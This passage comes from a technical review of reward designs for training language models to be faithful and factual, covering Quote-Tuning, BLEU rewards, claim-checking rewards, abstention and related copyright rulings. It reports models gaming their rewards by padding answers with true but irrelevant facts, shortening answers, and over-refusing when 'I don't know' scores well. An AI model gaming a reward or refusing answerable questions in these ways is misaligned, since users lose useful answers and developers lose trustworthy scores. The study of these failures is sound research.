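3. For each question, the program looks for two answers whose scores differ by more than 10 points and whose lengths differ by less than 10%. If several pairs qualify, it keeps the one with the highest average score. If none does, it drops the question.
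4. DPO trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

The model generates both answers in a pair, so the quoted parts usually fit the question and the surrounding text. Fine-tuning instead on the Wikipedia answers in Natural Questions was ineffective.

The length condition prevents the model from learning to write shorter answers, which it did without the condition because its QUIP scores tended to be highest at around 100 tokens. Its answers on Natural Questions averaged 116 tokens before training, 106 after training without the condition, and 118 after training with it.

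### More quotation, and somewhat more truth

The table gives average QUIP scores for Llama-2-7B-chat. The model was trained only on Natural Questions, so ELI5 tests whether the effect of that training extends to other questions.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 34.9 | 26.8 |
| Prompt asking for answers based on Wikipedia | 36.2 | 28.0 |
| Best of 32 answers by QUIP | 50.4 | 37.6 |
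| Quote-Tuning | 54.5 | 41.4 |

Picking the best of 32 answers comes close to Quote-Tuning, but it requires generating 32 answers to every question whenever the model is used. Quote-Tuning generates the extra answers only during training. It also raised the scores of three newer models on Natural Questions: Llama-3.1-8B from 33.0 to 43.0, Gemma-2-9B from 30.0 to 44.9 and Starling-7B from 33.8 to 44.4. After Quote-Tuning, Llama-2-7B-chat scored between 0.7 and 1.6 points lower on four tests of general ability.

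Training the model to quote sometimes also made its answers more accurate. When asked who has won the most NBA MVP awards, the original model named LeBron James, with four, "followed closely" by Bill Russell, with five. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six.

Zhang and colleagues also tested for a wider effect using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, although nothing in the reward measured truth. The model also became a little more cautious, and the share of informative answers fell from 92.0% to 89.5%. When asked whether rats are good at cooking, for example, it replied that it had no information about their cooking abilities, which counts as truthful but not informative. Caution can't explain the improvement in the combined measure, because an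 answer has to be informative to count. The most likely explanation, which Zhang and colleagues also give, is that Wikipedia is more reliable than much of a model's training text. If so, the benefit comes from the choice of corpus, and quoting an unreliable corpus could make a model less truthful.

### What an overlap score cannot detect

QUIP compares characters, so a false sentence can get a perfect score. Suppose the small corpus above also contains "Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were the first people to walk on the Moon." If a model then writes "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay were the first people to walk on the Moon," that sentence scores 100%. The two corpus sentences share the words "were the first people to", which take up 26 characters including the spaces at both ends, so every 25-character string in the false sentence appears in one of the true ones. A true sentence can also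 score 0%, as "Hillary and Tenzing got to the top of Everest before anyone else" does.

Requiring longer matches would block this splice, but many of Wikipedia's millions of sentences share long stock phrases. "In the United States in the" is already 27 characters, and finding it in Wikipedia is no evidence that an answer is right about its subject. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward treats many short quotes the same as a few long ones, though long ones are more useful.

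Their sample answers also show that the score tracks quality only loosely. One question was about the maximum data rate of 802.11a, a Wi-Fi standard. The original model correctly answered in one sentence that it was 54 megabits per second, and scored 7.1. The trained model scored 32.3 with an answer that gave the same figure but also included when the standard appeared and what people use it for, which someone who wanted the number wouldn't need.

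In another example, the trained model gave the correct premiere date for the 14th season of *Grey's Anatomy*, which the original model had got wrong, but added that the season "is currently ongoing", years after it had ended. The answer still scored 79.4. A sentence about the present in the training text can also go out of date, and a model that quotes it will repeat it as current.

If the corpus is wrong, as the Everest leaflet was about the Tibetan side, a quote repeats the mistake, and a reader who checks the quote will find what appears to be confirmation. Even a correct encyclopedia contains false statements, because it reports mistaken beliefs in order to reject them. A quote that starts one clause too late can make the encyclopedia seem to endorse such a belief.

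The matches may be more useful to a reader than to the training algorithm. If a program highlighted the matching text in the first example, a reader could see that "scale Everest" still needs checking, which the averaged score does not show. But highlighting would not flag the Moon sentence, because every character in it belongs to a match. Even after training, nearly half of the strings in the average answer matched nothing in Wikipedia, so a reader would still have plenty to check. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the quotes helped people verify answers.

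### Rewards for resembling a reference answer

An older kind of reward compares the model's output with one good answer instead of a whole corpus. Early work on RL for summarisation used ROUGE, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording the model reproduces. This made a benchmark score the training target, but ROUGE doesn't directly compare the output with the article. When the reference summaries contain details that the article lacks, as many in XSum do, the reward encourages the model to add such details.

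Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, revived the idea for general instructions. They used BLEU, a measure from machine translation:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ ln pₙ)

pₙ is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference, for n from 1 to 4, and wₙ is the weight on sequences of length n. The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the answer.

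The basic faithfulness reward lets a model score well by writing very short answers, and the brevity penalty prevents this. With a 74-word reference, BLEU would multiply the score of a 14-word answer by exp(1 − 74/14), or about 0.014.

BLEU can agree with human preferences almost as often as large reward models do when its reference answers are good. Chang and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared, and had several strong models write reference answers. With five references, BLEU gave the users' preferred answer the higher score 74.2% of the time. Two large reward models trained on human preferences did so roughly 76% to 78% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer matched users' preferences 65.1% of the time. With a single reference from a model of only half a billion parameters, BLEU did worse than choosing the longer answer.

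They then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, training on the 5,000 instructions (out of 50,000) where the starting model's answers least resembled the references. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with a trained reward model and above the 40.0 it reached by imitating the same references. With random rewards it reached only 35.3, so most of the gain depended on the BLEU scores.

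The trained model's answers were also more factual. They scored higher on VeriScore than those from both alternatives on two of three sets of questions, and matched those from the model trained with a reward model on the third. Wording shared with a reference can evidently be a partial sign of factual accuracy when the references are accurate and detailed.

An example from Chang and colleagues suggests how BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer, can favor a correct answer, and why it is a weak signal of correctness. A user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. An answer with the right figure, 6.1 billion, scored 0.18, and one giving 6.955 billion scored 0.10. The correct number was only one of the matches with the reference, and the language headings also counted. An answer that copied the reference but changed the number would have scored higher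 than both. The researchers also found that BLEU agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics, where two correct answers can look very different.

### Rewards for predicting the training text

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also uses the training text, but rewards the model for predicting it rather than quoting it. The model reads the start of a passage, reasons about what might follow, and predicts the next token or few tokens. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the true continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. Training uses GRPO, which compares eight attempts at each position.

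In one of their illustrations, the text begins "Electric force grows with charge" and continues "size and decreases with distance squared". A model receives a reward of 1 for predicting "size" but 0 for predicting "magnitude", though the physics is the same.

"Reinforcement Pre-Training" trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics problems and their solutions, skipping positions that a small model found easy to predict. On the hardest positions in new problems, the original model predicted the next token correctly 20.4% of the time without reasoning, and the trained model reached 23.8% with reasoning. The original model scored only 1.4% when it reasoned first, so most of what the trained model learned was how to reason before predicting a token. The training also improved results on other tests. For example, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions,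 rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

Dong and colleagues point out that exact matching leaves little room for reward hacking, because vague answers and refusals receive no reward. But the reward has the same target as ordinary pre-training, which is whatever comes next in the text. If the next word in the Everest leaflet is "Tibetan", the model is rewarded for predicting "Tibetan". A model could become much better at this without becoming more likely to stay within a document a user gives it, and Dong and colleagues did not test for that. A later method, *RLP* (2025), which also rewards reasoning before prediction but needs no verifier and works on ordinary web text, has the same limitation as a way to train faithfulness.

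### Why a KL penalty is not a faithfulness reward

The KL penalty keeps a model close to its earlier self by comparing the probabilities from the two versions. This comparison does not include the training text, so the penalty does not necessarily keep the model close to that text.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the starting model gives the right one 40% of the time and the wrong one 60%. Training the model to be always right produces a divergence of ln(1/0.4), about 0.92, while training it to be always wrong produces ln(1/0.6), about 0.51. The penalty is therefore larger for the improvement than for the deterioration.

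Any faithfulness beyond the starting level has to come from the reward. The KL penalty and the reward are also independent in practice, since Dong and colleagues rewarded their model for matching its training text without using the penalty.

### Training models not to repeat their training text

*ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite goal to Quote-Tuning. It trains models to stop reproducing memorised text because of concerns about copyright, plagiarism, privacy and creativity.

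To find text that the model had memorised, they gave it the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents, compared the next 32 tokens it generated with the real ones, and kept the 16,000 closest matches. A larger model then paraphrased each passage, and they used DPO to train the original model to prefer the paraphrase to the real text. Quote-Tuning also uses DPO, with the same comparison against the starting model, so that comparison doesn't determine whether a model moves towards its training text or away from it.

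The table shows how often the models reproduced text. For web pages and books, the figure is the share of passages that the model continued with substantial overlap. For creative writing, it is the share of 11-word sequences that also occur in the Pile. The last column is the share of famous books and poems whose opening the model could recite on request. Tulu-3-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions.

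| Model | Web pages | Books | Creative writing | Recited on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| With ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| With ParaPO, copying allowed | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |
| With ParaPO, copying forbidden | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |

The basic method nearly eliminated copying from books, but the model also lost almost all of its ability to quote on request. The last two rows come from a version trained to follow prompts that permit or forbid copying. In half of its paraphrase pairs, the prompt permits copying and the original counts as the better text. In the other half, the prompt forbids copying and the paraphrase counts as better. The training also included ordinary preference data. With copying allowed, the model could still recite nearly as well as before. With copying forbidden,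 it copied much less from the web, but its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 78.2 to 71.9.

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, so in principle a model could be faithful to everything it has read without quoting any of it. A string-matching reward such as QUIP would give that model no credit.

### Copyright and privacy

Copyright protects a text's wording but not its facts, so a reward for verbatim overlap encourages a model to reproduce the protected part. Courts have begun to decide when doing so is unlawful.

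In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, over lyrics by nine songwriters. GEMA had argued that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple requests (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court held that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this memorisation was itself a copy under copyright law. On that view, a developer could be liable for what a model has memorised as well as for what it writes. OpenAI appealed in December 2025 (law firm MME, 2026), and the appeal was still listed as pending in September 2026.

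In July 2026, the same court ruled against the music company Suno and ordered it to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). It again treated memorisation as copying. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) contrasts this view with a British ruling in a case between Getty and Stability AI. The law on memorised text therefore differs between countries, and a higher court may still change it in Germany.

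The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union concerns retrieved text. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot's answers based on news articles. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court that such answers may freely repeat an article's facts. But they can infringe a publisher's rights if they reuse its form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot got around a barrier such as a paywall. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he also considers training on protected works generally lawful under an exception for text and data mining. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

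The publisher's example also involved an unfaithful summary. Its article reported a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Gemini added a 25-metre pool and complaints from critics, neither of which the article mentioned. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Szpunar thought this example probably did not infringe, but that he also rejected the idea that paraphrasing automatically makes an answer lawful. So a developer can't avoid the legal question just by training a model to change the words, though the test he proposes could still allow a faithful answer that reports the facts in its own way.

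In the United States, the New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI. As of early November 2026, they were still awaiting a ruling on whether OpenAI's use of their work was fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting the corpus for Quote-Tuning to trusted public sources. Wikipedia is a sensible choice because its licence allows copying, but the licence also requires credit. The Bloom filter doesn't record which article a string came from, so a developer would need a separate search to find the article to credit.

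Privacy is a harder problem for both approaches. If a model has memorised someone's home address, a paraphrase reveals it as surely as a quote does. Training a model to reword its training text protects privacy only if the rewording removes the private detail.

Rewarding a model for quoting one corpus could also change how much it copies from others. ParaPO trained Llama-3.1-8B on passages from the web, yet the model stopped copying from books and reciting poems, so a model's tendency to copy apparently extends across sources. Quote-Tuning might therefore make a model more likely to repeat private or copyrighted text as well as Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues warn that others could use similar methods to extract sensitive information from a model, but they measured overlap only with Wikipedia.

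## Can answers be rewarded for agreeing with documents the model never sees?

A string match can show that Wikipedia contains the same words as an answer, but not that the answer is right. A grader can instead look up documents on the question and judge whether they support each claim, however the model words it. The model being trained never sees these documents and answers from stored knowledge, as a chatbot does when someone asks a question without attaching a file.

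When the model never sees the documents, the reward is closer to a test of truth than of faithfulness. A single score for a whole answer can hardly teach the model new facts, so it mostly learns which imperfectly memorized claims are safe to state.

The score depends heavily on which documents the grader finds. Many graders count a true claim as unsupported if the search finds nothing to support it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked claims in biographies against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. For models that wrote long answers, switching to the article lowered precision (the share of claims the grader found supported) by about 20 points.

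### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, at Meta, designed a reward of this kind for long answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write out its reasoning and then answer. VeriScore checked the claims in each answer against web search results. The reward was

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

where T is the number of claims and F is the number supported. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

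The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second rewards detail, with a logarithm that makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. The third is meant to keep the answer relevant and useful. Its judge is the model as it was before training.

Suppose one answer makes 9 claims, all supported, and another makes 50, of which 40 are supported. With natural logarithms, and leaving out the third term, they score as follows:

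| | 9 of 9 supported | 40 of 50 supported |
|---|---|---|
| F/(T + 1) | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| log(1 + F) | 2.30 | 3.71 |
| Reward with λ = 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Reward with λ = 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.16 |

The long answer scores higher than the short one only when λ is above about 0.08. Choosing λ therefore means deciding whether 31 more correct claims are worth 10 wrong ones. The right choice surely differs between someone browsing and someone checking a drug interaction, but λ is the same for every question.

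An early experiment showed why precision and detail are not enough. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and offered to explain immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

### What each term did

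Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the model with different combinations of the three terms. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
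| No training | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The number of supported claims rose when only precision was rewarded, even though the model could have raised its precision by giving less detail. One reason may be the 1 added to the denominator, which slightly favours long answers: 9 correct claims out of 9 score 0.90, but 50 out of 50 score 0.98. However, GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers better only 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the facts had little to do with the question.

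Adding the detail term gave the best precision in the table and nearly the most supported claims, but GPT-4o judged the answers to be the worst. The model had raised both scores by adding general statements that were correct but irrelevant, so a developer who looked only at factuality scores would have picked this version.

With the relevance term, GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers slightly more often than the original model's, and precision fell by less than two points compared with rewarding precision alone. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues made this their main model, so their headline results come from a model trained without a separate detail term.

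They also trained a model with DPO on pairs that differed in precision but had similar lengths. It reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. They didn't choose the pairs for relevance, so this result doesn't show that DPO is the worse algorithm.

No people checked these answers. The training and the final tests sensibly used different models to extract and verify claims, but both used the VeriScore method, so the tests would miss the same kinds of errors as the training.

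Amatya and colleagues also fell short when they independently tried to reproduce the gains. They started from the same model but trained it for 400 steps, a tenth of the original amount, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Precision rose from 61.9% to 64.7% on general questions and from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies, but the number of supported claims fell on both. With so little training, the result is better evidence of how much training the method needs than of whether it works, but nobody has yet confirmed the full result.

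### Padding with true facts

A relevance bonus doesn't fully remove the incentive to pad. An answer with 40 of 50 claims supported scores 0.784 on the precision term. If the model adds 50 true but irrelevant facts, the term rises to 90/101, or 0.891. The model gains 0.107 without correcting any claims, which is slightly more than the 0.1 it would lose if the padding made the judge stop preferring its answer.

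*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, warns that when the penalty is the share of claims that are wrong, a model can lower it by adding correct statements of little value. One dangerous error among 50 harmless truths then draws a smaller penalty than the same error among ten, though the patient who reads it is no safer.

Amatya and colleagues looked for supported but irrelevant claims in the answers of the model they had trained with Meta's reward. They found some in 36% of its biographies, and biographies with more of them tended to get higher rewards. But the other methods that produced long answers also included such claims. When the researchers stopped counting irrelevant claims, precision on biographies fell from 34.2% to 30.1% for the trained model and from 35.1% to 28.3% for the untrained one. So the reward favors padding, but the model doesn't seem to have learned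 to pad more in this short training run. The ablation by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues is better evidence that a model will learn to pad.

One solution is to build relevance into precision. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) counts a statement as a success only if it is correct and necessary for answering the question. It then takes a weighted harmonic mean of coverage, the share of listed desired points that the answer includes, and this stricter precision. Suppose the answer about Leon Wildes had contained one useful fact and 19 correct but unnecessary facts about immigration law. Meta's precision term would be 20/21, or 0.95, while the stricter precision would be 1/20, or 0.05. The combined score would also be low, because a harmonic mean stays low when either of its parts is low.

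The necessary statements still have to be identified, which is hard to do automatically. When two members of Amatya's team checked a language model's relevance labels by hand, they found that the labels were correct for 99% of the claims the model kept but only 55% of those it removed. A reward based on such labels would discourage much useful detail.

### One contradiction and the reward is zero

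Chen, Asai and colleagues' binary reward, described earlier, doesn't count claims. It drops from 1 to 0 if the answer contradicts the retrieved pages even once, so adding true facts can't make up for an error.

The table compares this with a continuous reward based on VeriScore, for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare answers to everyday instructions and is also one of the ten general tests.

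| Training | Wrong claims in long answers (%) | Wrong answers to short questions (%) | Average of ten general tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| Continuous reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 62.2 | 53.9 |

On long answers, the two rewards gave similar results for this model, but the binary reward did clearly better for the smaller Qwen3-4B (37.7% of claims were wrong, compared with 46.9% for the other reward). The differences were larger on short questions and AlpacaEval.

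Much of the improvement on short questions came from abstention. The response "I don't know" contradicts no document, so it earns the full reward. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Correct answers fell only slightly, from about 20% to 18% of all questions. When the researchers made the model answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not made it less able to answer correctly.

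A model that always said "I don't know" would get a perfect score, but the KL penalty prevents this. As described earlier, the ideal solution to the penalised objective multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by exp(R/β) and then rescales. Every answer without a contradiction has R = 1, so all of them get the same boost. If the original model was twice as likely to give a detailed correct answer as to decline, the trained model should be too. Chen, Asai and colleagues use this to show theoretically that the method makes answers with errors less probable while preserving the relative probabilities of those without.

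The protection depends on a large enough penalty, though. When β was too small, the model learned to write very short answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

### Is the binary reward really better?

The comparison may be unfair to the continuous reward, which apparently had no relevance term in this experiment. In Meta's own ablation, GPT-4o came to prefer the original model's answers when the reward lacked this term, and the fall from 54.7 to 42.2 on AlpacaEval looks like the same problem. The table shows that a binary reward can work without a relevance term, but not that it beats Meta's full method.

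A binary reward can still make the model's general answers worse, as it did when Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5. They also tried a continuous reward for the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, and the model exploited it by making correct but less relevant statements. The strict standard, applied to the whole answer, seems to be what matters.

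A comparison by other researchers found almost no difference on long answers. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with each reward, again using VeriScore for the continuous one. They scored answers with an F1 that combines precision with the number of supported claims, averaged over five sets of questions:

| Model | No training | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
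|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of reward. Llama gained more than six points with either, while the two smaller Qwen models gained essentially nothing. (Because the measure counts supported claims, it penalizes a model that leaves out a correct claim it was unsure of, if the answer then falls short of the expected number.)

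The case for the binary reward is therefore strong for short questions, where declining to answer is often the best a model can do. For long answers, its main advantage may be that developers don't have to balance three terms.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does to long answers

As on FACTS Grounding, long answers are more likely to fail under all-or-nothing scoring. If each claim again has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims is free of errors 90% of the time and one with 50 claims only 36% of the time.

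This makes the claim that training preserves the distribution of error-free answers less reassuring. Suppose the original model gives a short answer half the time and a long one otherwise, and 71% of its error-free answers are short. A model that kept exactly this error-free distribution would give the short answer 71% of the time, up from 50%. If each claim were only 95% likely to be right, the figure would be 91%.

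A binary reward can also leave the model with nothing to learn from, because GRPO ignores a group in which every answer fails. If each answer has 50 claims and each claim is 95% likely to be right, a group of eight answers has a 53% chance of containing no passing answer. At 90% per claim, the chance is 96%. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check facts, states more generally that this happens whenever an output has several required parts and the model can't reliably get them all right together. A binary reward also gives an answer with one mistake the same credit as an answer with twenty.

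The reward used by Chen, Asai and colleagues is probably less prone to this because it penalizes only contradictions, so more answers earn it. In the biographies their model generated, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. That is close to ideal, but most of the original model's claims were wrong, so there were many to remove.

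A stricter version did make answers less detailed. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 only if the reference documents supported every claim. They trained two small models on a mixture of short questions, questions with a long document in the prompt, and open questions for which only the grader saw the documents. They used no KL penalty, but subtracted up to 0.2 from the reward for answers with little information.

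Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct gives the number of right and wrong claims per answer, before and after training:

| Test | Model | Right claims | Wrong claims | Answers with no errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen3-4B | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | 5.0 → 44.2 |
| Biographies | MiMo-7B | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 | 1.0 → 10.0 |
| LongFact | Qwen3-4B | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 38.0 → 73.0 |
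| LongFact | MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 | 32.0 → 51.5 |
| Document in the prompt | Qwen3-4B | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 | 47.1 → 79.4 |
| Document in the prompt | MiMo-7B | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 | 35.0 → 79.4 |

On biographies, where the models initially got most things wrong, training removed many errors with little loss of detail. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for answers of several paragraphs, 85% to 90% of the claims were already correct before training. Qwen3-4B lost about 3.2 correct claims for each error removed, and MiMo-7B lost about 2.4. With a document in the prompt, MiMo-7B lost almost four. An all-or-nothing reward seems to remove more correct detail when the model is already better. This matters because the strongest current models make far fewer errors than these did.

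(The last column also flatters the trained models, because an answer that made no claims counted as free of errors. The trained Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of the biographies.)

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to bring the detail back. In one, a judge compared the trained model's answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one. This didn't increase the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge chose the shorter ones. In the other, the reward included the number of claims as a fraction of the original number. The answers got longer, but their accuracy was the lowest of the three approaches on all three tests.

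They also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims. This continuous reward gave slightly better accuracy per claim but little improvement in the share of error-free answers. The test is cleaner than most because the checker and training data stayed the same, and it again suggests that the choice between all-or-nothing and continuous rewards matters less than it first appears.

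Checking the reasoning as well as the answer improved results when the prompt included a document but worsened them on LongFact. Wang and colleagues suspect that the checker treated tentative ideas as false claims, even when the model later corrected them. That would train the model to avoid writing out ideas it was unsure of. In the end, they had the model summarise its reasoning and checked only the summary.

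A developer can also keep the all-or-nothing check and add other reward terms. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) compares the check alone with versions that add either Meta's detail and relevance terms or a reward for covering a list of points the user needs. Because the terms are added, an answer with one error can still receive some reward from the other terms, which also gives GRPO differences in reward to learn from.

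### Rewarding what the model already knows

Another approach is to list, before RL begins, what a good answer could contain. In the Baidu paper *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build this list from the model's own correct claims. They sample eight answers to each question from the original model, split them into claims, and check each claim against Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and trivia from the supported claims and use the rest as a checklist for that question. They also train a small reward model on the supported and refuted claims to predict whether a claim is true.

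During RL, the grader compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing. The rewards are

recall = consistent ÷ all items

precision = consistent ÷ (consistent + contradicted)

truthfulness = average score from the reward model over the answer's claims

Suppose an answer correctly includes six of a checklist's ten items, contradicts one and leaves out three. Its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 6/7, or 0.86. If the model deletes half of its correct claims to be safe, recall drops to 0.3. Adding irrelevant facts doesn't raise recall, since they aren't on the list, but it could still raise the truthfulness score.

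The best version gave truthfulness half the weight and the other two a quarter each, with small additional terms for format, length and general quality. The table shows the results for a pre-trained Qwen2.5-14B when Li and colleagues varied these weights. Precision and recall come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%. The last column compares answers on LongFact with the original model's.

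| Reward | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.5 | 66.1 | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4 | 67.8 | 95.0 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 55.2 | 68.1 | 94.6 |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4 | 36.9 | 36.8 |

The truthfulness reward alone made the model cautious, and the checklist alone did not make it more accurate. Using both raised precision by almost 12 points without making its answers less detailed. Giving truthfulness more weight still raises precision and lowers recall, but this combination scores higher than the original model on both.

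The preference figures are so high partly because the comparison is with a model that had never been trained to follow instructions. In a fairer test, which started from the instruction-trained version, precision on LongFact rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%, while recall, now measured against 64 supported claims, rose from 41.2% to 68.6%. The main benefit was that answers included more of what the model had already learned, at about the same accuracy.

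The method also scores answers quickly because it does the searching in advance. After a one-off 20 hours of preparation, it took about 2 seconds to score an answer, compared with 11 for VeriScore on the same parallel setup.

The checklist can include only facts that the model produced in its eight attempts, so an answer can score full marks and still leave out the main point. Checking the claims against Wikipedia removes many of the model's mistakes, but it can't add facts missing from all eight attempts.

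## What should a model do when the source does not contain the answer?

Suppose someone gives a model the Everest leaflet and asks how long the climb took. The leaflet doesn't give a duration, so a faithful model should decline to answer.

A reward for support alone does not reliably teach a model when to refuse, because the model's incentive depends on how refusals are scored. If the checker accepts "The leaflet doesn't give the duration" as supported, the refusal earns 1.0. No answer can earn more, and any answer might contain a mistake, so the safest policy is to refuse every question, including those the leaflet answers. If refusals earn 0, the model never gains by refusing. "They climbed Everest in May 1953. It took them three days" would earn 0.5 for the supported date, even though the model invented the three days. The copy penalty and the binary reward described earlier both made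 models refuse more often.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this for a model that can't answer everything correctly. Maximising correct responses drives the rate of mistaken refusals to zero, because a guess has some chance of being right and a mistaken refusal has none. Minimising wrong answers drives that rate to 100%. They show that rewarding a model for using exactly the necessary evidence avoids both extremes. The proof relies on idealised assumptions, which held more than 80% of the time in their tests.

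A reward can score abstention higher than error. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model samples one correct answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers. With a reward that only distinguished correct from incorrect, GRPO would give the abstention and the wrong answers the same advantage, −0.58. With three levels, the abstention gets +0.30 and each wrong answer gets −0.90. But abstaining scores the same whether or not the source contains the answer, so the grader must distinguish these cases to teach the model when to abstain.

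### The same question with and without the answer

PFaithBench, which produced the earlier finding that most of 39 models lean towards answering, tests whether a model can tell if a source contains the answer. For each question, Zhang and colleagues prepared one source that contains the answer and another that they altered as little as possible to remove it. One question asks when Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The first source mentions the beginnings of compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852", and the second is identical except that it omits those four words. A faithful model should answer "1852" with the first source and "I don't know" with the second.

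The benchmark contains 3,344 of these pairs. In 1,000 of them, the answer depends on several passages, and the researchers replaced a necessary passage with an irrelevant one. In the other 2,344, a language model rewrote the source, and two postgraduate students checked that the answer was gone. This second group has 762 questions about single passages and 791 questions that each appear twice, once with a true source and once with a false one.

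The prompt told every model to answer only from the source and to write "I don't know" if the source was insufficient. If y⁺ is the response to the sufficient source and y⁻ the response to the insufficient one, the main measures are

over-answering = P(y⁻ is any answer, right or wrong)

over-abstention = P(y⁺ is "I don't know")

leakage = P(y⁻ is the correct answer)

Leakage is meant to detect the use of stored knowledge, as when a model answers "1852" when the source does not give the date. The table gives averages over the four sets of pairs. The last column is the share of pairs for which the model answered correctly when the source was sufficient and abstained when it was not.

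| Model | Over-answering (%) | Over-abstention (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6 | 2.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.9 | 6.4 | 55.2 |
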